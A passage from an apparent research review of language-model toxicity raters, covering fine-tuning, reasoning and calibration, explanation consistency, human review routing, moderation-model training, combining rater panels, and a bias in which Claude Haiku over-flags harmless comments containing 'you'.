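| Changing weights | 0.857 | 85% | 13% |
| Preference training | 0.865 | 85% | 12% |

Ordinary training did badly because only 4% of the training comments were toxic, so the model learned to answer no too often. Oversampling, which shows the model the toxic comments more often, improved the results most.

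The changing weights then raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, or about 47 comments. The model caught about 90 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 43 more harmless ones. Part of the effect therefore resembles that of lowering the cut-off, although the model added about twice as many correct flags as false alarms.

In the last stage, the model learned from more than 3,000 pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. This added 0.8 points, or about 11 comments, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

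Delaval and colleagues say the changing weights make the model more faithful, meaning that its verdict follows from its reasoning. But these results measure whether the verdict matches the human label, and a model can match human labels more often while relying less on its reasoning.

The training data make this plausible. When a human annotator labelled a difficult comment, Delaval and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini's reasoning unchanged, even if the human disagreed with its verdict. Some training examples may therefore contain reasoning for one answer followed by the opposite label. Giving the label 625 times the weight of a reasoning token, as in the third epoch above, would teach the model to produce that label despite the reasoning.

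No experiment in the paper removes the score, so its effect on the verdict is unknown. The simplest test would be to train the model twice on the same comments, once with the score and its justification and once without. A test that takes less compute would be to change the score in a finished analysis from 4 to 8 and let the model answer again. If the verdict rarely changed, the score would contribute little. If it nearly always changed, the model would in effect be applying a cut-off to the score.

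The paper also doesn't compare Qwen3-4B with a version trained only on the labels. CamemBERT, an older French language model, reached 81% after label-only training on the same data, but the two models are too different for a fair comparison. GPT-4o-mini reached 87% on the same benchmark when prompted to answer with one word. At most, the analysis helped the small model match a stronger one, and part of that improvement may have come from the labels alone.

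### Labels with and without reasoning

Many researchers expect reasoning to help. The 2026 review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* concludes that explicit reasoning significantly improves results on nuanced datasets, where hostility may depend on irony, metaphor or knowledge of the world. Results from direct comparisons are more mixed.

The clearest gains from reasoning appear in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which compared nine models on memes with and without a step-by-step prompt. Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.022 on average for hateful memes and by 0.079 for Arabic memes in four propaganda categories. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of every category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

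The larger gain partly reflects how badly some models did without reasoning. Llama put about 95% of the Arabic test items in one category and was only 7.0% accurate. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on those memes without the step-by-step prompt. The models' explanations also got worse on both datasets, even as their labels improved.

Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning on ordinary comments. They gave GPT-3.5 a step-by-step prompt for 1,000 comments, half of them toxic, and F1 was 0.74, against 0.75 with their usual prompt. Precision stayed at 0.69 and recall fell from 0.84 to 0.81, so the model missed about 15 more toxic comments. This result comes from one old model, and if the step-by-step prompt still put the rating first, as the usual one did, the reasoning came too late to affect the rating.

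A study can also find no effect of reasoning because the model reasons in both conditions. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, studied this problem in mathematics, logic and language tasks. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing prevented the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They tested the effect by starting the model's answer for it and stopping it a few words later. For one leading commercial model, reasoning improved accuracy on mathematics problems by 16.0 percentage points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over answers to a prompt that merely asked for no working.

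This problem is less likely to explain the GPT-3.5 result, because the usual prompt asked for the rating before the explanation. It matters more for current models. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Anyone who compares a "direct" toxicity label with a reasoned one should check how much the model wrote or reasoned before giving each label.

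A model that appears to reason may not be applying the rules it was given. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models with moderation rules that changed with the setting. A health forum, for example, might permit sexual topics. The models often failed to adjust their labels, especially when the rules differed from general safety norms. The researchers conclude that models often only imitate reasoning and fall back on memorised rules of thumb.

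Training a model to explain itself may help when labelled data are scarce. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to explain a post and then label it, and compared it with the same model trained on labels alone.

| Task | Explanation and label: macro-F1 | Share of training data used | Labels only, all training data: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive or normal | 0.64 | 6% | 0.72 |
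| Explicit, implicit or no hate | 0.69 | 7% | 0.62 |
| Type of implicit hate | 0.60 | 57% | 0.67 |

The explaining model did better on one of three tasks despite training on far fewer of that task's posts. However, it had first trained on HateCOT, a separate collection of about 52,000 posts with explanations, and its training also used a method that contrasts explanations of right and wrong labels. The comparison is evidence that these methods together reduce the labelling a task needs, but it can't isolate the effect of writing an explanation before the label.

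### What reasoning does to a strict cut-off

Accuracy can improve while performance gets worse for anyone who can tolerate few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, had models classify prompts to chatbots and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning. They calculated a score from the token probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" after any reasoning, and chose the cut-off that kept false alarms to 1% of the safe texts.

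Reasoning generally improved accuracy but made this strict cut-off much less useful. A version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

The cause was overconfidence. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to have uncertain scores. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, including those for texts the model got wrong. Chegini and colleagues read the score after each token of reasoning about one harmless prompt, and the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. When a harmless text scores as high as the most harmful ones, a cut-off high enough to exclude it excludes them too.

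Written numbers gave different results in another test, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B also wrote its confidence in its classification on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of unsafe texts caught when false alarms were limited to 1%.

| Texts and type of score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All nine safety test sets, token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| All nine safety test sets, written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |
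| ToxicChat, token probability | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| ToxicChat, written confidence | 25.8% | 28.3% |

Reasoning made the written numbers somewhat more useful, though on average they still did worse than token probabilities obtained without reasoning. This gives some support to the French design, in which the model reasons before it writes a score. But confidence that a text is unsafe is not the same as the severity of an insult, and none of these test sets consists of forum comments.

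Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain recovered part of the loss from reasoning. With this instruction, the share of toxic messages it caught on ToxicChat when reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, though answering without reasoning still did better overall.

Chegini and colleagues also tested averaging two scores, one taken before reasoning and one after. They report this for a related task, in which QwQ-32B detected answers that a source document did not support. On questions about COVID-19, with false alarms limited to 1%, the score before reasoning caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers, the score after reasoning 70.6%, and the average 79.2%. Across the test sets, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two scores.

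The average has an advantage over the French pipeline because a mistake in the reasoning can't affect the first score. A forum with access to token probabilities could try the same method on its own labelled comments. It would have to run the model twice on each comment, once with the full reasoning.

### Whether the reasons support the verdict

Even if reasoning doesn't improve the labels, it could help moderators check a decision or explain it to the commenter, provided the stated reasons support the verdict. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stayed consistent with the reasons they gave. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, as well as Ministral-8B, on texts from five datasets, including Civil Comments and ToxiGen.

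Each model first labelled a text toxic or non-toxic and listed its reasons. The researchers then showed it the text and those reasons again and asked whether it needed more reasons to justify the label. Finally, they tested the reasons separately. If the label was toxic, they showed the model one reason at a time and asked whether that reason was enough. If the label was non-toxic, they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the remaining reasons needed any addition.

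The models' first answers were plausible and gave relevant reasons. In the second stage, the 70-billion-parameter Llama confirmed its full list of reasons for more than 90% of the texts. The 8-billion-parameter version called its list sufficient for about 40% to 60% of the texts, but added further reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B called its reasons sufficient only three times across all five datasets, and often repeated its verdict instead of answering the question.

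No model did well in the last stage. Mothilal and colleagues scored how firmly each model accepted a single reason as sufficient for a toxic verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.36. The largest model scored between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on the dataset, although it had accepted its complete lists of reasons.

That last result may be less damaging than it looks. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any one toxic element is enough to make a text toxic, but a backhanded compliment may be toxic only because it combines a condescending tone with a stereotype. A model would then be right to treat neither reason as sufficient alone. The French pipeline relies on combining signals in this way. The scores also depend on automatic measures of confidence and similarity, which the researchers did not compare with human judgements of the explanations.

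A failure at the second stage is harder to excuse, because a model that rates its reasons as sufficient and then adds more has given inconsistent answers. Neither stage tests whether the reasons caused the verdict, so a model could give consistent reasons that played no part in it.

Models can also give reasons for a wrong verdict. To create training data, Nghiem and colleagues gave models posts with deliberately incorrect labels and had them write explanations to fit. They then trained the models to prefer the explanations of the correct labels. A moderator therefore still needs to compare a fluent justification with the comment, checking in particular that it identifies the right target and doesn't mistake a quotation for the writer's own view.

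## Using scores to route, train and combine

Moderators have time to compare a model's justification with the comment for only a limited number of comments. A toxicity score can select those comments, even if nobody trusts it as a label. Developers can also use scores to train another model, or combine the scores of several raters.

### Clearing the easy comments

Delaval and colleagues had 53,622 French comments to label, and fewer than 5% of them were toxic. To avoid reading tens of thousands of harmless comments, they used GPT-4o-mini to filter out the easy ones. They counted a comment as non-toxic if the model labeled it non-toxic or gave it a score of 3 or lower.

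| Model's verdict | Score of 0 to 3 | Score of 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | Non-toxic | Non-toxic |
| Toxic | Non-toxic | A person decides |

The rule covered about 90% of the comments, and a native French speaker labelled the other 5,400 or so. The model never labels a comment toxic by itself. This suits GPT-4o-mini, which labels too many comments toxic, so its "non-toxic" answers are more trustworthy. But a toxic comment goes unread if either the verdict or the score is wrong.

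Delaval and colleagues tested the rule on a sample of 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic comments. They report 100% agreement with human annotators, with a margin of 2 percentage points, but not how many of the 500 comments the rule covered. The rule can only label comments non-toxic, so with perfect agreement it covered at most the 250 non-toxic ones. The margin also implies a minimum. By the formula in the paper's appendix, if all n labels match, the lowest plausible agreement rate is n / (n + 3.84), which is 98.5% for 250 comments and 97.5% for 150. A margin that rounds to 2 points therefore means the rule covered roughly 150 to 250 comments.

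Even with agreement of at least 98%, the rule could still miss many toxic comments because it cleared about 48,000. If 2% of those were toxic, it missed almost 1,000, while the person found only about 2,500 among the rest. The next table shows the probability that a random check of 250 cleared comments would find no errors.

| Share of all toxic comments missed | Toxic comments among those cleared | Chance that 250 cleared comments include none |
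|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 80 | 67% |
| 10% | about 280 | 24% |
| 20% | about 625 | 4% |

A perfect result therefore makes it unlikely that the rule missed a fifth of the toxic comments, but the rule could still have missed a tenth. The check would be stronger if people had labelled all 500 comments without using the rule. It would then show that the rule cleared none of 250 toxic comments, which would make a miss rate above 1.5% unlikely. The paper doesn't explain how the sample was chosen.

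The perfect agreement may also depend on which annotator the rule is compared with. A second annotator called 40 of the 250 non-toxic comments (16%) toxic or possibly toxic. If the rule covered more than 210 of the 250, it must have labelled some of those 40 non-toxic. It would have covered about 235 if the sample was typical of non-toxic comments.

GPT-4o-mini's results with another prompt give a rough idea of what it can miss. On the balanced French benchmark, it answered with one word and no score, and its accuracy of 87% and precision of 81% imply that it missed about 3% of the toxic comments, or roughly 20 of 694. The paper prints three of these, none of which openly insults its target: a joke about a woman's breasts, a defence of sex between adults and 15-year-olds, and a request for someone's leaked private images.

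The rule itself did not miss these three comments. Every toxic label in the dataset comes from a comment that a person read, so the longer prompts must have flagged them. That counts in favour of the longer prompts, but the benchmark can't be used to find toxic comments that the rule missed, because the dataset lists any comment the rule cleared as non-toxic. The only way to find them is to have people read a large sample of the cleared comments.

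### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Trusting every "non-toxic" answer works badly with a model that tends to miss toxicity. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) studied conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Hostility there is often dismissive or condescending rather than openly abusive. They tested Nemotron-3-Super, a large open model, on 898 labelled conversations. It classified all 696 harmless ones correctly but missed half of the 202 toxic ones.

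Their solution was to train a second program to predict when a model's verdict is wrong. In a single call, Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, gives a yes-or-no verdict on a conversation and scores it from 0 to 10 in eight categories:

- hostility towards a person
- hostility towards code, tools or decisions
- dismissiveness
- escalation, meaning that the conversation grows more tense
- subtle criticism
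- how much of the conversation is hostile towards people
- signs of agreement or resolution
- remarks that call out bad behaviour

The eight scores go to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests such as whether the escalation score is above 4. The forest learned from the 898 labelled conversations which combinations of scores tend to accompany a wrong verdict. For example, high scores for both resolution and hostility towards code could mean either a quarrel or a frank technical debate.

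Escalation, subtle criticism and hostility towards code made up 78% of the scores' total importance in the forest. Hostility towards a person made up only 4%, which suggests that Ministral's verdicts are usually right when an insult is obvious.

Rahman and colleagues compared this forest with other ways of choosing conversations for a person to review. The counts below are calculated from their precision and recall figures. The last column assumes the reviewer corrects every wrong verdict they see.

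| How conversations are chosen | Sent to a person | Wrong verdicts among them | Wrong verdicts in total | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence is below 9 out of 10 | 15 | 6 | 42 | 36 |
| Forest using confidence and verdict | 101 | 24 | 42 | 18 |
| A second model disagrees | 87 | 4 | 78 | 74 |
| Forest using the eight scores, confidence and verdict | 88 | 53 | 78 | 25 |
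| Forest using only the eight scores | 80 | 54 | 78 | 24 |

The eight scores flagged 69% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 14% for low confidence. Ministral usually reported high confidence even when it was wrong, and a confidence cut-off of 7 or lower flagged no mistakes. Adding a second model, Qwen3 14B, doubled the number of calls but was almost useless, because it repeated 74 of Ministral's 78 mistakes.

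However, these percentages make the comparison with confidence look more one-sided than it is. The two methods that use only confidence and the verdict started with 42 wrong verdicts instead of 78, apparently because Rahman and colleagues collected confidence with a separate prompt that did not ask for the eight scores. After review, the forest that used confidence and the verdict would leave 18 mistakes, six fewer than the preferred method, but would need 21 more reviews. Asking for eight scores and a verdict together may have made the verdict worse, much as questions about several criteria can interfere with one another in a single prompt. Asking for the verdict and the scores in separate calls could avoid this.

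Rahman and colleagues then applied their method to 124,757 conversations from 340 software projects. The forest flagged 1,874 conversations (1.5%), which two of the researchers reviewed in about 16 hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 from non-toxic to toxic. Only 9% of the flagged conversations had wrong labels, compared with 68% in the development data, because mistakes are much rarer in ordinary conversations. But a random selection of the same size would probably have contained only four or five mistakes.

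They also checked 5,000 conversations that the forest had not flagged, a test the French rule lacks. Four of the 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic were toxic, and seven of the 200 it had labelled toxic were harmless. Scaled up to the whole collection, the four misses suggest about 100 missed toxic conversations, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 260. The final dataset contains 946 conversations labelled toxic.

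By these estimates, human review raised the share of toxic conversations found from about 75% to about 90%. These figures are more informative than the 99.9% overall accuracy that Rahman and colleagues report, since labelling every conversation non-toxic would already be about 99% accurate. The true number of misses could be higher than estimated, because the reviewers saw Ministral's verdict and explanation while judging the flagged conversations and followed the same procedure for the 5,000.

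The French rule would have sent a person only the conversations that Ministral had called toxic, so it would have missed all 155 of the toxic conversations that the review recovered. A forum needs to know which kind of mistake its model usually makes before choosing a routing rule.

### Teaching another model to score

A strong language model can add severity scores to texts labelled only safe or unsafe, and a smaller model can learn from those scores. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a moderation model for platforms that differ in strictness. The model rates chatbot prompts and replies. Hate and harassment form one of its seven categories of harm, so the results apply only partly to toxicity.

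The scores came from Doubao-1.6-Pro, a model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Its rubric divides a scale of 0 to 100 into five levels of severity, each 20 points wide. Some scores contradicted the safe or unsafe label that the text already had. Ding and colleagues trusted the label in these cases and rescaled every score to fit it, with a range of 0 to 40 for safe texts and 40 to 100 for unsafe ones:

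new score = bottom of range + (raw score / 100) × (top of range − bottom of range).

Suppose the model gives a text a raw score of 70. If the existing label is "safe", the new score is 0 + 0.7 × 40 = 28. If the label is "unsafe", it is 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82.

| Raw score | New score if labelled safe | New score if labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 46 |
| 30 | 12 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 70 | 28 | 82 |
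| 90 | 36 | 94 |

After rescaling, no safe text scores higher than an unsafe one, and the order within each group stays the same. But the formula also changes scores that were already consistent with the label. For example, it raises an unsafe text's score from 70 to 82, which moves the text from the rubric's second-highest level to its highest.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 texts that people had rated from scratch. The table shows how often three models agreed with those ratings before and after rescaling.

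| Texts | Model | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Doubao-1.6-Pro | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| Prompts | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| Prompts | GPT-5 | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Replies | Doubao-1.6-Pro | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| Replies | DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 54.7% |
| Replies | GPT-5 | 52.8% | 56.3% |

Agreement rose by about two to four points for every model. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the existing labels add information the models did not have. Doubao still disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the prompts and a third of the replies. It was better at ranking texts by severity, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for replies, where 1 means an identical order.

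Qwen3-8B first trained on Doubao's explanations and the rescaled scores. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. It gained one point for naming the right category of harm, lost one for naming the wrong category, and could earn up to two more for a score close to the target. With a target of 82, for example, a score of 62 adds 2 − 4 × 20/82 = 1.02 points.

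Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that learning the scores helped. On replies, the full method reached an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 65.8% when the reward depended only on the category. Before reinforcement learning, rescaling had raised the average from 75.3% to 77.7%. The matching result for prompts is unusable because the published average without rescaling is lower than all three results it is supposed to average.

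A platform that uses FlexGuard still chooses a cut-off, such as 20 for strict rules, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for loose ones. The cut-off applies to FlexGuard's own scores, and Doubao's scores are used only for training. On a benchmark with three levels of strictness, FlexGuard's average F1 on prompts was 81.8% with cut-offs chosen on a labelled sample and 80.3% with the three preset cut-offs. The best competing system reached 77.3%. FlexGuard's F1 also fell less between the strict and loose rules, from 84.0% to 78.3%, while that of Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, fell from 83.0% to 67.1%.

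FlexGuard's advantage largely disappears on older benchmarks that have only one set of yes-or-no labels. It averaged 84.0% for prompts, compared with BingoGuard's 84.4%, and 88.3% for replies, compared with the best competitor's 87.6%. Its lead on the new benchmark may also be partly due to how Ding and colleagues labeled the data. Annotators corrected a language model's draft labels, using the same five severity levels that FlexGuard learned.

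### Combining raters that share mistakes

How much it helps to average several models' scores depends on how far their mistakes overlap. If each of p raters has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / p).

If 20 raters make unrelated errors, their average has only 5% of a single rater's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 52.5%, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 50%. On GitHub, Qwen3 repeated nearly all of Ministral's mistakes, which suggests that the correlation can be high.

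*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) and *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) are designed to reduce the influence of shared errors. Both papers test panels of small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters each, on 5,000 texts from Civil Comments. Each model rates each comment from 0 to 9 using a rubric that describes every level but gives no examples. The cut-off is 4.5, so the lowest rating that counts as toxic is 5, "borderline toxic".

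CARE works from the ratings alone. It assumes that each rating reflects the comment's true toxicity and also hidden factors that affect several raters, such as a comment's length. The calculation starts with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the ratings, which shows which raters move together after allowing for all the others. CARE splits this matrix, Θ, into two parts:

Θ = S − L.

S contains a few direct links between particular raters, and L contains the effects of a few hidden factors on many raters. CARE treats the strongest factor in L as true toxicity and gives more weight to the raters that follow it most closely. A second version divides the raters into three nearly independent groups and uses patterns across all three to separate the factors.

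Zhao and colleagues illustrated the separation on a set of answers to questions by adding an artificial rater that was sensitive to an answer's length. CARE gave this rater a weight of 0.74 on a second factor, length, and only 0.10 on the quality factor. Gemma 3 1B, a real model in the panel, also had a high weight on the length factor, at 0.60.

CARE's main weakness is its assumption that the strongest factor shared by the raters is toxicity. Yue and Vance's models shared a tendency to flag harmless comments containing "you". If such a tendency dominated a panel's ratings, CARE could measure it instead of toxicity. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues where the shared error dominated the links between pairs of raters, the accuracy of the first version of CARE fell towards chance. The three-group version remained accurate, but it was given the correct groups in advance and a small labelled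 sample.

VoirDire tests raters by changing something about a text that shouldn't affect its rating, such as its formatting or wordiness, and having the same models rate it again. If the meaning has stayed the same, any change in the ratings is an error. VoirDire records how much each rater's scores change and which raters' scores change together. It can then remove part of that change from the scores and give more weight to raters that distinguish between comments but react little to the rewrites.

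As a simplified example, suppose two raters' scores rise and fall together across comments. Rewriting changes rater A's scores by an average squared amount of 1 and rater B's by 4, and the two raters' changes are unrelated. Ignoring a small correction that keeps the weights stable, the best weights are inversely proportional to those numbers, so A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. If A gives a comment a 6 and B gives it a 2, the plain average is 4.0, which is below the cut-off, but the weighted average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, which is above it.

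The two papers report the following accuracies on Civil Comments. Dawid–Skene is a 1979 method that estimates each rater's reliability from how the raters agree.

| Way of combining the ratings | Accuracy in the CARE paper | Accuracy in the VoirDire paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.690 | 0.715 |
| Majority vote | 0.691 | 0.702 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.735 | not reported |
| CARE, strongest factor | 0.778 | 0.747 |
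| CARE, three groups | 0.749 | 0.731 |
| VoirDire | not available | 0.739 |

CARE and VoirDire both beat the plain average, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The better version of CARE gained 8.8 percentage points in its own paper and 3.2 in VoirDire's. Dawid–Skene, which does not model shared errors, achieved about half of the larger gain. VoirDire gained 2.4 points, slightly less than CARE's 3.2, although it had the best result on the other 11 datasets in its paper, none of which was about toxicity.

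Shin and Sala used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so an accuracy of 0.739 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues describe their comments only as a random subset. About 92% of a truly random sample of Civil Comments would be non-toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate than every method in the table. Their sample was therefore probably balanced too, and neither paper shows how the methods perform when toxic comments are rare.

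Both methods also need some human labels. CARE calculates its weights without them but uses a labelled 15% of the data to choose its settings. On Civil Comments, VoirDire used labelled comments to select two kinds of rewrite from 22 candidates and to tune its settings. The tuning left the scores unchanged, so the whole gain came from the weights. The final calibration took 1,280 extra ratings (20 raters each scoring 32 rewritten comments of each kind), far fewer than the roughly 100,000 needed to rate the original comments. Trying the other kinds of rewrite took more ratings.

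VoirDire has a particular difficulty with toxicity because a comment's wording can be part of what makes it toxic. Shortening "With respect, I think you may have missed the point" to "You missed the point" keeps the claim but makes the comment ruder. A rater that gives the shorter version a higher toxicity score is right, but VoirDire would count the change against the rater. The automatic checks on rewrites compare features such as length, numbers, negations and shared words, but don't measure rudeness. Having people rate a sample of the original and rewritten comments would show which kinds of rewrite leave toxicity unchanged.

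## What agreement with human labels can and cannot show

So far, the main test of a model rater has been how often its labels match human ones. Measures such as kappa and F1 summarize the mistakes across a whole collection but don't show which comments the model mislabels. If most of the mistakes are on one kind of comment, the labels are unfair to the people who write that way, and researchers who use them may draw false conclusions about the forum they are studying.

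### How Claude Haiku treats the word "you"

Yue and Vance found this kind of pattern in their 1.25 million news comments. They counted the second-person words, such as "you", "your" and "yourself", in each comment that the crowd had called non-toxic. The table shows how often each rater wrongly flagged these comments as toxic. The single crowd rater is one of a comment's raters, compared with the majority of the others.

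| Rater | Flagged, no "you" | Flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, an older classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Longer comments have more room for both "you" and insults, but the pattern also appeared among comments of similar length. It was just as strong among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or abusive in any other way. Haiku flagged 8.3% of these comments when they didn't contain "you" and 42.9% when they contained it four or more times.

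People who address each other directly may also be ruder, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns in each comment. Haiku labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". In clearly harmless replies at least two levels down a thread, replacing "you" with "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. The reverse change, in similar replies that contained "they" but no "you", raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. The word "you" itself therefore causes part of the effect.

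The crowd's labels can be doubted here. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though most people would take it as an insult. An insult is also more likely to make someone leave a discussion if it is aimed at them than if it is about an absent person, so some of the flags that disappeared when the "you" was removed may have been right under Jigsaw's definition. The experiment can't show how many, because nobody rated the edited comments.

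But mislabelled insults can't explain the flag on the article recommendation. When asked whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks, which is what the human raters there had looked for, Haiku also flagged harmless comments containing "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it. A single "you" made no such difference in conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party.

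Rerunning Haiku would not have exposed the problem, since its second set of labels was almost identical to the first.

### From a biased rater to a false trend

Researchers have long asked whether discussions become more toxic as they go on. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply depth when measured with the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level when measured with Haiku's. That rise adds up to almost 5 points between a top-level comment and the fifth level of replies, on a site where 7.6% of comments are toxic.

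The rise comes from the way people use "you". Among harmless comments, 23% of those at the top level contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of such words, the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's disappeared. When they rewrote every "you" in a 5% sample of the data, the difference shrank by two thirds.

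A rater whose error rate varies by level can show a trend that does not exist. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every level from 0 to 6, and a rater correctly flags 80% of them at each level. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at level 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. It then flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5% of all comments at level 0 and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 11% = 17.9% at level 6. The share of flagged comments rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the share of toxic comments stays the same. The rater's kappa is still 0.58, far higher than that of any language model tested on the news comments.

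For any straight-line trend of this kind,

reported trend = (recall − false-alarm rate) × true trend + effect of uneven false alarms + effect of uneven recall.

If a rater's mistakes are unrelated to depth, the last two terms are zero on average. The first term makes the trend look weaker but can't reverse it, as long as the rater flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. Differences in the false-alarm rate across depths account for 90% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's.

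A common remedy is to measure a rater's recall and false-alarm rate on a labelled sample and divide the reported trend by the difference between the two rates. Haiku's recall is about 65% and its false-alarm rate about 19%, so the divisor is 0.46 and the "corrected" trend is 0.93 / 0.46 = 2.02 points per level. The division undoes the weakening but also magnifies the effect of the uneven mistakes, so the false rise more than doubles.

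High agreement does little to rule out such errors in principle. Yue and Vance proved that a rater with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, though the extremes require every mistake to fall where it distorts the trend most. In practice, raters with higher kappas usually distorted the depth trend less in six of the seven collections Yue and Vance studied. No rater with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend, but on the news comments, only classifiers trained partly on the same crowd's labels reached a kappa that high.

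A model's ratings can also put communities in the wrong order. For 74 pairs of the larger news sites in the collection, the crowd's labels clearly showed one site to be more toxic than the other. Haiku reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

### Why matching the crowd's flag rate is not enough

When Yue and Vance compared seven models at the crowd's flag rate, using 0-to-100 ratings for the Claude models, most of them still distorted the trend. A low cut-off therefore seems unlikely to be the whole cause, even though Haiku flagged about three times as many comments as the crowd. The crowd's depth trend was −0.16 points per level in this 5% sample, and the last column shows how far each model's trend was from it.

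| Model | Kappa with the crowd | Flags on harmless comments: four or more "you"s compared with none | Error in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 times as often | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 times as often | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 5.0 times as often | +0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 3.3 times as often | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3.6 times as often | −0.07 |
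| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 4.0 times as often | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 3.3 times as often | +0.19 |

The two models that agreed best with the crowd had the largest errors in the trend. Toxicity rose by 0.23 points per level in Haiku's ratings but fell by 0.22 in Gemma's labels, which was close to the crowd's result.

Matching the flag rate sets how many comments a model flags, but the model's ranking still determines which ones. If a harmless comment with several "you"s scores higher than a harmless one without any, it is more likely to stay flagged as the cut-off rises. Deep replies contain more "you"s, so they still get more than their share of the flags. The stricter cut-off reduced Haiku's error, which was +1.19 with its usual four-level answers in the same sample. But Haiku's ratings overstated the trend at every flag rate from 2% to 30%.

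Gemma's good result is partly luck. It also flags too many comments containing "you" as toxic, but its other errors shift the trend in the opposite direction, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The effects might not cancel out on a forum where people address each other more or less often.

Changing the prompt didn't help either. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the false rise grew by 0.26 points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering added 0.83 points. Eight labelled examples improved kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but added 0.29 points, so choosing the prompt by kappa would have made the false rise worse. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to, which should explain why a reply says "you", also increased it.

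Claude models were the only commercial models in the study, and all the comments were in English. Other companies' models may consistently misjudge different kinds of comments.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Researchers can still use a biased rater if people label a sample of the comments and the researchers use those labels to correct the result. Yue and Vance call their version of this method Threadsafe. A statistical model first predicts how likely each comment is to be toxic, using the language model's score, the scores of older classifiers and the comment's place in the thread. People then label some of the comments, and the estimate is

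toxic comments = sum of all predictions + sum of (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.

The human label is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic, and the second sum covers only the comments that people labelled. A comment with a 1-in-10 chance of selection stands for ten comments, so its error counts ten times.

As an invented example, suppose a forum has 1,000 top-level comments and 1,000 deep replies, and people label 100 of each at random.

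| | Top-level comments | Deep replies |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments predicted among all 1,000 | 70 | 90 |
| Toxic comments predicted among the 100 in the sample | 6 | 10 |
| Toxic comments in the sample according to people | 7 | 7 |
| Correction | (7 − 6) / 0.1 = +10 | (7 − 10) / 0.1 = −30 |
| Corrected estimate | 80 | 60 |
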